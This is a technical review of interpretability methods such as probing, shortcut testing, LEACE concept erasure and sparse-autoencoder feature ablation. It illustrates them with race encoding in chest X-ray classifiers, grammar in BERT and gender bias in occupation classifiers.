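The argument also rests on differences in error rates. Glocker and colleagues set one threshold for all patients to give an overall false positive rate of 20%. A false positive for the label "no finding" means that the classifier labelled an ill patient as healthy. In CheXpert, this happened to 23% of scans from ill Black patients, compared with 20% for White and Asian patients. In MIMIC-CXR, a second collection, the rates were 25% for Black, 19% for White and 17% for Asian patients.

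Such gaps can arise without any use of race. Imagine a classifier that labels 30% of ill patients under 60 as healthy and 15% of older ones, whatever their race. Its false positive rate is 27% in a group where 80% of the ill patients are under 60, and 22.5% in a group where half are. Black patients in CheXpert were on average five to eight years younger than the others.

To remove such differences, the researchers resampled the test sets so that the racial groups matched in size, age and disease rates. The "no finding" rate for Black patients fell to 20% in CheXpert and 21% in MIMIC-CXR, close to the other groups. The gaps had also stayed much the same when the researchers tested each classifier on the other's collection. Both results suggest that most of the "no finding" gap came from the make-up of the test sets.

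A gap remained for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). In the resampled CheXpert data, the classifier detected 72% of effusions in Black patients, 78% in White patients and 80% in Asian patients. The AUC was also slightly lower for Black patients. In MIMIC-CXR, Black patients had the highest AUC of the three groups, but the classifier called their scans positive less often, whether or not they had an effusion.

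A classifier that subtracted a fixed amount from every Black patient's effusion score would produce this MIMIC-CXR pattern. The subtraction would push more scores below the threshold without changing the ranking within the group, and so without changing the group's AUC. Such a classifier would resemble the additive phone classifier, with race in place of the hand. But milder disease among Black patients could also lower their scores.

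Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers, each a simple classifier on top of a frozen network, and found that the pattern is common. Within each of two hospitals, none had a significant racial difference in AUC, although the groups were so small that a typical test in MIMIC-CXR could have missed a difference of 0.08. False positive rates differed significantly by race in 107 classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other. Such differences also appeared when the frozen network had random weights, so they don't require a network that has learned to recognize race. But the simple classifier on top could still have picked up race from the random features, so this result doesn't rule out that the classifiers use race.

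### One network for disease, sex and race

Glocker and colleagues next trained a single network to predict disease, sex and race together. They reasoned that if race helped with diagnosis, training the network to predict it should improve the diagnoses, but the disease AUCs hardly changed. The AUCs for race and sex were about 0.17 and 0.07 higher, respectively, than those obtained from the frozen layers of the ordinary disease classifier. That classifier therefore encoded both much less strongly than a network can.

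A weak encoding can still affect decisions, and a group's AUC doesn't change when all of its scores shift together. In MIMIC-CXR, the false positive rate for effusion was 22% for White patients and 15% for Black patients with the ordinary classifier, and 23% and 11% with the combined one. The gap grew from 7 to 12 points while both groups' AUCs stayed the same. We would expect this if the combined network used race, since effusion is rarer among Black patients in these data. But this compares only one network of each kind, and two training runs can differ by chance.

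The researchers applied principal component analysis to the states to see how the information was arranged. It finds the direction along which the states vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. In the combined network, sex dominated the first component, disease the second, and race the third and fourth. Neither the racial groups nor the sexes differed significantly along the disease component. In the ordinary classifier, disease dominated the first component, and only Asian and Black patients differed significantly along it.

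The separate components are weaker evidence than they seem, because the last layer can combine any of the state's 1,024 numbers, including directions outside the first four components. In both networks, the output scores for effusion differed significantly between Black patients and each of the other groups. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the classifiers use race, but say their methods could miss weak effects. They don't determine what caused the effusion gap. Doctors may have misdiagnosed some groups more often, which would put errors in the labels that resampling can't correct.

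*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* interprets the similarity to the ImageNet network more confidently, as a sign that racial shortcut learning was minor or absent. The similarity doesn't support that conclusion, because the disease classifier could still use the race information that an ImageNet network would also have extracted.

In a follow-up, *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) inspected a large network pre-trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays. Along its first three components, 10 of 12 comparisons between races or sexes showed significant differences, compared with 4 of 12 for the ordinary classifier. Classifiers built on the network also had larger performance gaps between groups. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*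 reports that a model encodes more demographic information than radiologists can infer and has larger gaps than they do. Stronger encoding occurred with larger gaps in these comparisons, but the systems also differ in many other ways.

### Shortcut testing

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, varied the strength of the encoding on purpose. They gave a disease classifier a second output that predicts an attribute such as age, and updated the shared layers' weights θ by

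θ′ = θ − η(∇L_disease + λ∇L_age),

where each L is the error on one task and η is the step size. A positive λ pushes the shared layers to encode age more strongly. A negative λ reverses the age gradient, so training removes information that helps to predict age. The researchers trained 125 networks, five for each of 25 values of λ. For each one they used a probe to measure how strongly it encoded age, and also measured how much its error rates changed with the patient's age. If unfairness rises and falls with the encoding across the series, they conclude that the training procedure produces a shortcut.

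To check the method, the researchers made two altered versions of the effusion training data. In the biased version, patients with effusion were 11.2 years older on average than those without, while in the balanced version the two groups were about the same age. The correlations below compare the networks' ranks, and a positive value means stronger encoding goes with greater unfairness.

| Task and attribute | Correlation | p-value |
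|---|---|---|
| Effusion and age, original data | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion and age, biased data | 0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion and age, balanced data | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart and race | 0.47 | below 0.001 |
| Acne and age | 0.18 | 0.075 |

The test found the strongest shortcut where the researchers had added one to the data and none where they had removed the age difference. The altered datasets also show why a probe isn't enough to tell whether a network uses age. Among networks whose probes predicted age equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance changed by about 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data and by about 47% per decade after training on biased data.

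Shortcut testing is closer to a causal test than probing is, because it changes the encoding instead of only measuring it, then checks what happens to the decisions. But researchers control the encoding only indirectly, through λ. Reversing the age gradient may also remove signs of disease that are more common in older people. Because every value of λ requires new training, the result describes a way of training classifiers rather than one finished classifier. To test a finished classifier, researchers would have to remove the information from its internal state, as concept erasure does.

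The test detects whether a shortcut is present but doesn't measure its strength, and a small difference can change the result. Brown and colleagues report a shortcut for effusion in the original data and none for acne, though the two correlations, 0.22 and 0.18, are nearly the same. The result for race and enlarged hearts is much clearer. Some networks in that series were also fairer than the original without being less accurate, so at least part of the dependence on race wasn't helping with diagnosis.

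Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, found a similar relationship across networks trained with different settings. For effusion, the correlation between encoding race and unfairness across races was 0.71. They conclude that medical classifiers use demographic shortcuts, but a setting such as the learning rate could affect encoding and fairness separately. Their stronger evidence is that removing demographic information reduced the fairness gaps with little loss of accuracy on the original hospital's data. One such method also gave the smallest average gaps at other hospitals. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that altering the training images also made race harder to detect and improved fairness.

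### ICON decomposition

Shortcut testing requires many networks and considers one attribute at a time, while age, race, disease and scanner settings are often correlated. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, score a whole list of concepts together, using one trained network and a few hundred labelled images. They put the concepts and the correct answer into a table C, and the network's states at one layer into a table H. The method then finds weights u and v, each of length 1, that maximize

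Cov(Hu, Cv).

This method pairs a direction in the state with the mixture of concepts that varies most closely with it. It then subtracts the pair and repeats the search until a new pair would add almost nothing. Within each mixture, it assigns the concept with the largest weight all the variance that concept can explain, then assigns the next concept what it can explain of the rest, and so on. The shares of all the concepts and the correct answer, plus an unexplained remainder, add up to 1.

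This rule solves the problem of the invented network whose state held only a phone signal, from which a probe could detect hands with 95% accuracy. Given labels for both phones and hands, ICON ranks the phone first. The phone explains all the variance, so the hand gets a share of zero.

Rane and colleagues tested ICON on skin-cancer classifiers rather than chest X-rays. They pasted the outline of a microscope lens into between 0 and 90% of the melanoma training pictures. As that percentage rose, the lens's share of the variance that ICON could explain in the output rose from about 0 to 43%. They also tested the classifier trained without the lens, using pictures in which lens and melanoma were strongly correlated. ICON's score for the lens was below 1% in the last two layers, while a probe's score reached 12%. The lens appeared in that classifier's early layers and then faded, as expected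 of something a network encodes but doesn't use.

The method also gave plausible results for two brain-scan models. The first distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy, and ICON attributed its output mainly to sex. A model retrained on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated reached only 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For the second model, which predicted age, ICON attributed 77% of the variance in the output to age and less than 1% to all the other listed concepts combined. A probe ranked employment status highest after age, but a statistical test found no significant link between employment status and the prediction after controlling for age and the other selected concepts.

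The causal evidence in these experiments comes from pasting in the lens and retraining on balanced data. ICON itself only measures how concepts and states vary together, so a concept's share of the output can reflect something missing from the list, such as another difference between men's and women's brain scans.

A low share of the variance can also mislead when two correlated concepts both affect the score. Suppose the phone classifier's score is 3p + q, where p is +1 if a phone is present and −1 if not, q is the same for a hand, and the classifier answers "phone" when the score is above 3. A phone in a hand scores 3 + 1 = 4, but a phone on a table scores 3 − 1 = 2, so the classifier misses every phone without a hand. Because the phone and hand are both present or both absent in 95% of the pictures, ICON would attribute 98.8% of the variance in the score to the phone and only 1.2% to the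 hand. Painting out the hand would reveal the dependence, because the score would drop from 4 to 2.

Rane and colleagues measured ICON's accuracy in a simulation that doesn't cover this case. They calculated each concept's true influence by intervening on the process that generated the images. ICON came closer to it than seven other methods in the two internal layers they examined, though a standard regression measure was slightly better at the final output. But the concepts that affected the images were independent of one another, and the additional, correlated concepts had no influence, which favours a rule that gives shared variance to the strongest concept. The researchers describe ICON as observational and recommend follow-up tests for the concepts it singles out. When race is strongly correlated with something else on the list, a low score for race needs a follow-up test too.

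## BERT and grammar: removing encoded information from a language model

Researchers can test a trained network by removing information from its internal states and checking whether it performs its task worse. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applies this test to BERT, a language model that learned by predicting hidden words in sentences. BERT's state for each word is a list of 768 numbers, and linear probes can read a lot of grammar from it, such as whether the word is a noun or a verb. Nobody trained BERT to label nouns and verbs, so it may or may not need that information to predict words.

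### Amnesic probing

The test has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict a grammatical property from BERT's final states.
2. Delete the directions the probe uses, train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe beats the most common label by more than one percentage point.
3. Pass the altered states to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure its accuracy.
4. Go back to the original states, delete the same number of random directions, and compare.

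The last step is necessary because almost any damage to a network lowers its accuracy. If random deletion lowers accuracy as much as deleting the property does, the test gives no evidence that BERT uses the property.

These results are from tests where BERT's input included the word it had to predict. Before any deletion, it predicted the word correctly 94% of the time. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

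| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
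| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of information that is encoded but not used, at least at this point in the network. Probes detected them about 25 points better than guessing, yet removing them did no harm when the words were visible and lowered accuracy by only about a point when BERT had to predict hidden words. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

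The result for grammatical relations is much less informative, because removing them took 738 of the 768 directions, and removing as many random directions did nearly as much damage. With hidden words, the procedure required removing 820 directions, more than the state has, and targeted and random removal both left accuracy at 4.7%.

The evidence for parts of speech is stronger, partly because of the kind of mistakes BERT made. When words were hidden from BERT, removing the 12-label version of part-of-speech information lowered its accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, its predictions changed from "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final".

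Elazar and colleagues also checked whether the procedure had removed other information. They gave the correct labels back to the network and retrained its word-prediction layer. In the test with visible words, accuracy returned to near or above its original level for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74%.

### Does probe accuracy predict importance?

Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much word prediction worsened when the property was removed (p = 0.87). Elazar and colleagues concluded that a probe's success in detecting information doesn't show that the network uses it.

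The conclusion is sound, but the correlation is weak evidence for it, and the phrase boundaries are better evidence. The correlation covers only six properties, and the losses partly reflect how many directions the procedure removed. Named entities had the highest probe accuracy mainly because 86% of words share one label. If we rank the properties by how far the probe's accuracy exceeds that of always guessing the most common label, the correlation with the loss rises to 0.77.

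Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, studied a related question in 32 language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of probe to recover a sentence's grammatical tree, which links each word to the word it depends on, from the models' internal states. One, the structural probe, looks for a projection of those states in which the distance between two words matches the number of links between them in the tree. The researchers then tested the models on BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, and a model is right if it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability.

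Models whose states yielded better trees were not clearly better at grammar. The structural probe's score explained about 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy (p = 0.12), and the score of a probe that also identified the direction of each link explained none. Of BLiMP's 13 grammatical phenomena, only agreement between pronouns such as "himself" and the words they refer to was significantly related to any of the syntax probes' scores. Even that may be a coincidence, because a control probe trained on word meanings also significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms.

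Agarwal and colleagues also checked individual sentences in four difficult sets, recording whether the structural probe found the link that seemed most relevant, such as the one between a subject and its verb, and whether the model chose the right sentence. In three of the sets, the two outcomes matched only 40 to 60% of the time for most models.

These results show that a tree probe is a poor substitute for a grammar test. The models might still use the trees, since the study never altered their states to check. With 32 models, a correlation has to be about 0.35 to reach significance, so the study could have missed a modest relationship. Even if every model used its tree information, probe scores might differ only because a linear probe can read that information more easily in some models than in others.

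### Three ways to remove a property

Amnesic probing is only as good as its method of removal. Elazar and colleagues used *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had introduced to remove protected attributes such as gender. For a probe with a single direction w, one round multiplies the state by

P_w = I − wwᵀ/‖w‖²,

where I is the identity matrix. This is the same deletion of a probe's direction as before, written as a matrix. One round is rarely enough, because other directions often carry part of the same information. After m rounds, the complete operation is

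P = P_wₘ … P_w₂ P_w₁.

With more than two labels, each round can delete a direction for every label, which is how the total reached 738.

*Mean projection* doesn't train a probe. For each label i, it takes the average state u_i of the words with that label and the average state u_r of all the other words, and computes

w_i = u_i − u_r.

It then deletes all these directions at once. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that one such projection removed gender information about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the similarities between words less.

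The third method, *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure), rests on a theorem by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*. They proved that a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess, as measured by any convex loss, exactly when the average state is the same for every label. This is equivalent to zero covariance between the state and the labels. Many linear operations achieve this, and LEACE is the one that changes the states least on average:

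r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the average state. The matrix W rescales the states so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the part that covaries with the property, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a yes/no property, if Σ is the covariance matrix of the states (assumed invertible) and c is their covariance with the property, the formula becomes

r(x) = x − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c).

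Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the BERT experiment with all three methods in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, for the three properties whose original data were available. The table gives BERT's accuracy on visible words after each removal, with its accuracy after a random removal of the same size in brackets.

| Method | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, 45 labels | Part of speech, 12 labels |
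|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

INLP failed the random-removal control for two of the three properties, because removing random directions did more harm than removing the ones it had chosen. The other two methods removed only 41, 45 and 12 directions, and removing that many at random did almost no harm. Their losses are therefore much easier to interpret, and they are also far smaller. The original experiment suggested that BERT could hardly predict a word without grammatical relations, but when LEACE removes them, the loss is 7 points.

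The most damaging property to remove also changed, from grammatical relations with INLP to the 45-label parts of speech with the two newer methods. The 12-label parts of speech were the easiest of the three properties to probe, but removing them did the least damage under both newer methods. This supports the original conclusion better than the correlation did.

### Removing a property from one layer or from all of them

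The choice of method also affects which layers seem to matter for a property. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time. INLP removed 360 dimensions from the state and did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE removed 17, had little effect before layer 8, and did the most damage at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect at layer 11 after comparing the damage with that from random removal. Probes, however, detect parts of speech best in earlier layers.

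A small effect from removing information in an early layer is ambiguous, because later layers can restore the information. When Elazar and colleagues removed the 12-label parts of speech from any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, think BERT probably also encodes such properties nonlinearly, in a form that linear erasure can't remove. Their alternative is to replace the information by adjusting the state until a probe, which need not be linear, predicts a different value of the property.

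To prevent recovery, Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to every layer in turn, a method they call *concept scrubbing*. They tested it on LLaMA and Pythia, two families of language models that predict the next token, and measured the average error in bits per byte of text. When they removed part-of-speech information from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the error rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while random removal left it at 0.69. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, it rose from 0.62 to 3.20, compared with 0.63 after random removal.

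They take this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on parts of speech. But the scrubbed Pythia's error was higher than 2.66, the error of a model that ignores the context and predicts tokens only from how common they are. Losing parts of speech alone shouldn't make a model do worse than that, which suggests that scrubbing also disrupted something else.

### Erasing the hand and losing the phone

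Even a method that makes the smallest possible change can remove the wrong information when two concepts occur together. The invented phone classifier, which computes its score as 3p + 0q from a phone signal p and a hand signal q, shows how this can happen.

Suppose a researcher uses LEACE to erase the hand, fitting it on ordinary pictures. Coded as 1 for present and 0 for absent, both signals have a variance of 0.25. Both things appear in 47.5% of the pictures, so the covariance is 0.475 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225. In the classifier's own coding of +1 and −1, all these figures are four times as large, but the ratio of covariance to variance is 0.9 either way. In the LEACE formula c is then (0.9, 1), the fraction works out to q, and the state changes as follows:

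(p, q) → (p − 0.9q, 0).

LEACE has removed the hand's entry, but it has also subtracted most of the phone's.

| Picture | Share of pictures | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone and hand | 47.5% | 3 | 0.3 |
| Phone alone | 2.5% | 3 | 5.7 |
| Hand alone | 2.5% | −3 | −5.7 |
| Neither | 47.5% | −3 | −0.3 |

When a phone and a hand are both present, erasing the hand removes 90% of the phone signal, even though the classifier gave the hand a weight of zero. The scores keep their signs, so no decision changes in this simple example, but the probability the classifier assigns to a phone in a hand drops from 95% to 57%. If later layers add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the score, accuracy falls from 99.9% to 64%. The researcher would see this large loss and wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on hands.

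Neither control in amnesic probing would expose the mistake. Deleting a random direction from this two-number state removes half of the phone signal on average, and in a state with hundreds of numbers it would remove almost none, so erasing the hand information looks more damaging than erasing a random direction. If the researcher gives the hand labels back and retrains the last layer, that layer can add 0.9q to p − 0.9q and recover the phone signal perfectly. This recovery would seem to confirm that the missing hand information had caused the loss.

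The other methods do no better here. Mean projection removes 94% of the phone signal when both things are present. The first round of INLP deletes only q, which is harmless, but p still predicts hands with 95% accuracy, so the second round deletes p too and every score becomes zero. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, describe a worse possibility, in which the first probe detects the concept only through features of the main task, so INLP starts by damaging those features and leaves the concept itself untouched.

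LEACE guarantees only that linear probes fail to detect the hand. The first entry of the new state still takes a different value for each of the four combinations of phone and hand, so a nonlinear probe could detect every hand.

### Balanced data

The error disappears if the researcher fits LEACE on balanced pictures, with equal numbers for each combination of phone and hand. The covariance between p and q is then zero, so the operation becomes

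(p, q) → (p, 0).

Every score stays the same, and the researcher correctly concludes that the classifier doesn't use the hand. Mean projection and INLP also give the right answer on these pictures. The answer depends on the data used to fit the eraser, so testing on balanced pictures doesn't help if the eraser has already learned to subtract 0.9q.

After this corrected erasure, a probe trained on ordinary pictures can still predict hands from the phone signal. Reducing that probe to chance requires removing the phone signal too. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this conflict in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. When a task and an attribute are correlated, an erasure can hide the attribute from linear probes both in the whole dataset and within each task label only if it also removes the linear signal for the task.

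To fix this, they calculate the covariance between the state and the attribute separately for each task label, and erase only the parts of the state that covary with the attribute within a label. Since p never varies within the phone pictures or within the others, this method removes q and leaves p alone. It needs labels for both concepts and some examples of every combination, but not equal numbers of each.

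He and colleagues developed the method to protect privacy when hospitals share the internal states of image networks. In their 19,237 chest X-rays, a collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a chest tube, a common treatment for it, and in 11% of those without. They compare the two most typical groups, patients with both a collapsed lung and a tube and patients with neither. In a simplified model, they show that ordinary LEACE shrinks the difference in score between these groups to 23% of its original size, which is one minus the difference between the two rates. The same rule gives the 10% of the phone signal that remained. In tests on the X-rays, their method recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE.

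Balancing is harder for grammar. "The" is always a determiner, so nobody can collect sentences in which it is a noun. Erasing what determiners have in common may therefore erase much of what identifies "the", whether or not BERT uses parts of speech. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that removing the 12-label parts of speech with either newer method cut accuracy on determiners from 88% to 21% but didn't affect accuracy on verbs. This could be because BERT relies on grammar most for function words, or because erasing a class with few members removes more of what identifies each one.

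### Brackets and subjects

Correlated data can make an unused concept look important. Erasure can also make a concept look unimportant when the network has already used it at an earlier stage, as in the bracket-closing transformers of Sharma and colleagues. They probed for nesting depth and for the distance between brackets in the tree that the nesting forms. Deleting eight distance-encoding directions from the 64-number state lowered accuracy on distant pairs of brackets by 1.5 points, while deleting eight random directions lowered it by 48.5. Judged by this random-removal control, distance seems less important than almost anything else in the state.

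However, the probes read the state after the final layer, when the network has already found the matching bracket. It does this by *attention*, in which each position produces a query, compares it with a key from each earlier position, and takes information mainly from the best matches. In a working network, a closing bracket directs about 98% of its attention to its opening partner. When the researchers removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys, that share fell by 78 to 89 percentage points. Removing random directions as a control would make this evidence of use more convincing, because random deletions did so much damage elsewhere.

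Activation patching gave consistent results about the timing. The researchers changed an opening bracket to the wrong type, which made the network produce the wrong closing bracket. They then restored the closing position's original state at different stages. Restoring it before the final layer's attention step corrected none of the errors, while restoring it after that step corrected all of them. The perfect result is partly a consequence of the network's design, because no later step uses information from other positions.

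The same design works for ordinary grammar. In English, a verb agrees in number with its subject even when other nouns come between them, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". Sharma and colleagues trained four small transformers on sentences with up to three distracting phrases like "to the cabinet", whose nouns were randomly singular or plural. The transformers got the verb's number right more than 99% of the time, and probes could identify the subject's number with at least 99% accuracy.

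In three of the networks, blocking the single link from the subject to the verb in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance, so the verb depended on information that arrived through that link. The fourth network also carried part of the information through the first layer, so its accuracy collapsed only when the researchers blocked the link in both layers.

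## Professional biographies: removing gender from a classifier of occupations

The erasure methods used on BERT need labels for the concept they remove, and those labels don't help if two concepts always occur together, because erasing one also erases the other. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) builds such a case from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled with occupation and gender. In its training set, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. A classifier can label all these biographies correctly by learning about occupation, gender or both, so the labels don't determine which it learns.

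A second set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. On this set, a classifier that relies only on gender will match the occupation labels half the time, and vice versa.

The researchers averaged the internal states of Pythia-70M, a small language model, over the words of each biography and trained a linear classifier on the result. On the balanced set, its answers matched the person's occupation 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time. We can work out from these figures what it did when the cues conflicted. Let c be its accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and let k be its accuracy on male nurses and female professors. Then

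occupation accuracy = (c + k)/2 and gender accuracy = (c + 1 − k)/2,

which gives c = 99.3% and k = 24.5%. The classifier went by gender for about three quarters of the male nurses and female professors. Its accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 24.4%, which fits.

The balanced set is not quite a counterfactual test, because biographies of male and female nurses may differ in more than names and pronouns, for example in the specialties they mention. Stronger evidence would come from removing gender from the classifier's internal states and checking whether its answers change.

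### Sparse autoencoders

To remove gender without using gender labels, the researchers needed to split the internal state into parts that a person could recognize. The individual numbers in the state, often called neurons, are poor candidates because most respond to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites a state x as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large collection:

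x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε.

Each unit of the autoencoder, called a *latent*, has a fixed direction vᵢ and an activity fᵢ that depends on the input and is never negative. The constant b is the same for every input, and ε is the error, the part of the state that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. If x̂ is the reconstruction without the error, the standard training procedure minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

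The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second, the sparsity penalty, pushes most activities to zero. No one specifies which concepts the autoencoder should find. Researchers hope that any given text involves only a few of the concepts the model represents, so that the loss is lowest when the autoencoder describes a state using one latent for each concept present.

Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents at many points in Pythia-70M. In the main state after each layer, between 54 and 108 latents were active on average. The autoencoders failed to reconstruct 1 to 15% of the variance, so the latents did not capture all the information. Machine learning researchers interested in AI safety rated the latents that most influenced the biography classifier at 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, compared with 36.0 for the most influential neurons. Other people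 might have found the latents harder to interpret.

### SHIFT

The researchers' method, SHIFT (short for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each latent affects the classifier's output on the training set, and keep the most influential ones.
2. Have a person inspect each of these latents and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant latents by setting their activities to zero.
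4. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the same training set with those latents still ablated.

In the first step, the effect of latent i on input x is

m(x with fᵢ set to 0) − m(x),

where m is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Pythia-70M's autoencoders have about 600,000 latents in total, too many to ablate one by one. The researchers therefore estimated the effects from the gradient of m at ten points between zero and the latent's actual activity. This left 67 latents.

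For the second step, they looked at the passages of general text that activated each latent most strongly and at the words whose probability changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 of the 67 to be irrelevant. One of these responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. Many others detected gendered names or pronouns. The latents they kept included one that responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse) and one that responded to passages about science and academia.

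The table gives accuracy on the balanced set in percent. For gender, 50 is ideal.

| Classifier | Occupation | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons removed using balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 latents removed using balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
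| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The ablation changed the classifier's answers as we would expect if it had been using gender. Accuracy on male nurses and female professors, calculated as before, rose from 24.5% to 84.5%, while accuracy on the other two groups fell from 99.3% to 92.5%. Retraining brought the classifier close to the one trained on balanced data, even though it could have restored the shortcut, since gender still predicted every label in the training set.

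The concept bottleneck is a simpler baseline. It compares each biography's state with the states for 20 words about the two jobs, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and classifies the biography from those similarities alone. The method also relies on human judgement, but a person lists what is relevant instead of rejecting what is irrelevant.

Marks and colleagues abandoned a version of SHIFT that used neurons, because they could interpret almost none of them. Using balanced labels to choose the neurons still gave worse results than SHIFT, which is not allowed to use such labels. Using the labels to choose latents matched SHIFT on occupation, so the human judgements were about as good as the labels. SHIFT's apparent advantage on the worst group is less certain. With four groups of equal size, the other two figures for the label-chosen latents imply a worst-group accuracy of at least 68.4%.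 The reported figure is lower, so at least one of the three is probably wrong.

### Larger models

In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on two larger models and introduced a faster way to choose which latents to review. Their method, CircuitLasso, fits a linear model that predicts the label from the latents' activities at one layer, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. A person then looks for gender-related latents among those with the largest weights. The table gives occupation accuracy and worst-group accuracy on the balanced set, in percent.

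| Classifier | Gemma-2-2B, occupation | Gemma-2-2B, worst group | Gemma-2-9B, occupation | Gemma-2-9B, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.6 | 4.1 | 70.8 | 23.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 90.1 | 86.8 | 94.7 | 91.5 |
| SHIFT | 72.8 | 43.7 | 77.1 | 67.9 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 94.2 | 92.4 | 96.0 | 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso | 77.5 | 50.5 | 81.5 | 69.8 |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 95.1 | 92.9 | 96.9 | 91.5 |
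| Trained on the balanced set | 95.1 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 90.5 |

On Pythia-70M, the ablation produced most of the improvement, but on the Gemma models most of it came with retraining. SHIFT's ablation reduced the gender accuracy on Gemma-2-2B from 79.5% to 51.6%, so it removed most of the dependence on gender. The occupation information must have survived, because retraining recovered it. The old classifier's weights probably no longer suited the altered states. Retraining alone would not have been enough, because the original classifier was trained on the same biased data without ablation.

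CircuitLasso took 107 seconds on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 908 for SHIFT, but neither figure includes the time people spent interpreting latents. Yin and colleagues describe its accuracy as comparable to the strongest baseline's and sometimes slightly better, but they present speed as the main benefit. SHIFT ranks latents by their estimated effect on the classifier, whereas CircuitLasso ranks them by weight, and a large weight shows only that a latent helps to predict the label. As with a probe, a latent can be predictive without the classifier using it, so the causal evidence comes from the later ablation.

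The concept bottleneck did about as well as retrained SHIFT on Gemma-2-9B. When a person can easily list words for the relevant concepts, the extra work of training and interpreting an autoencoder seems to bring little benefit.

### Replacing the human reviewer

Human review is too slow for comparing hundreds of autoencoders, so *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for autoencoders, turns SHIFT into an automatic score called *spurious correlation removal*. The test trains a classifier on biased data, uses a probe to find the latents most associated with the unwanted concept, and ablates between 5 and 500 of them. The score measures how much of the bias this removes. Among more than 200 autoencoders, the *Matryoshka* type scored best. In this type, the first few latents have to reconstruct the state on their own, then a larger group that includes them has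 to do the same, and so on.

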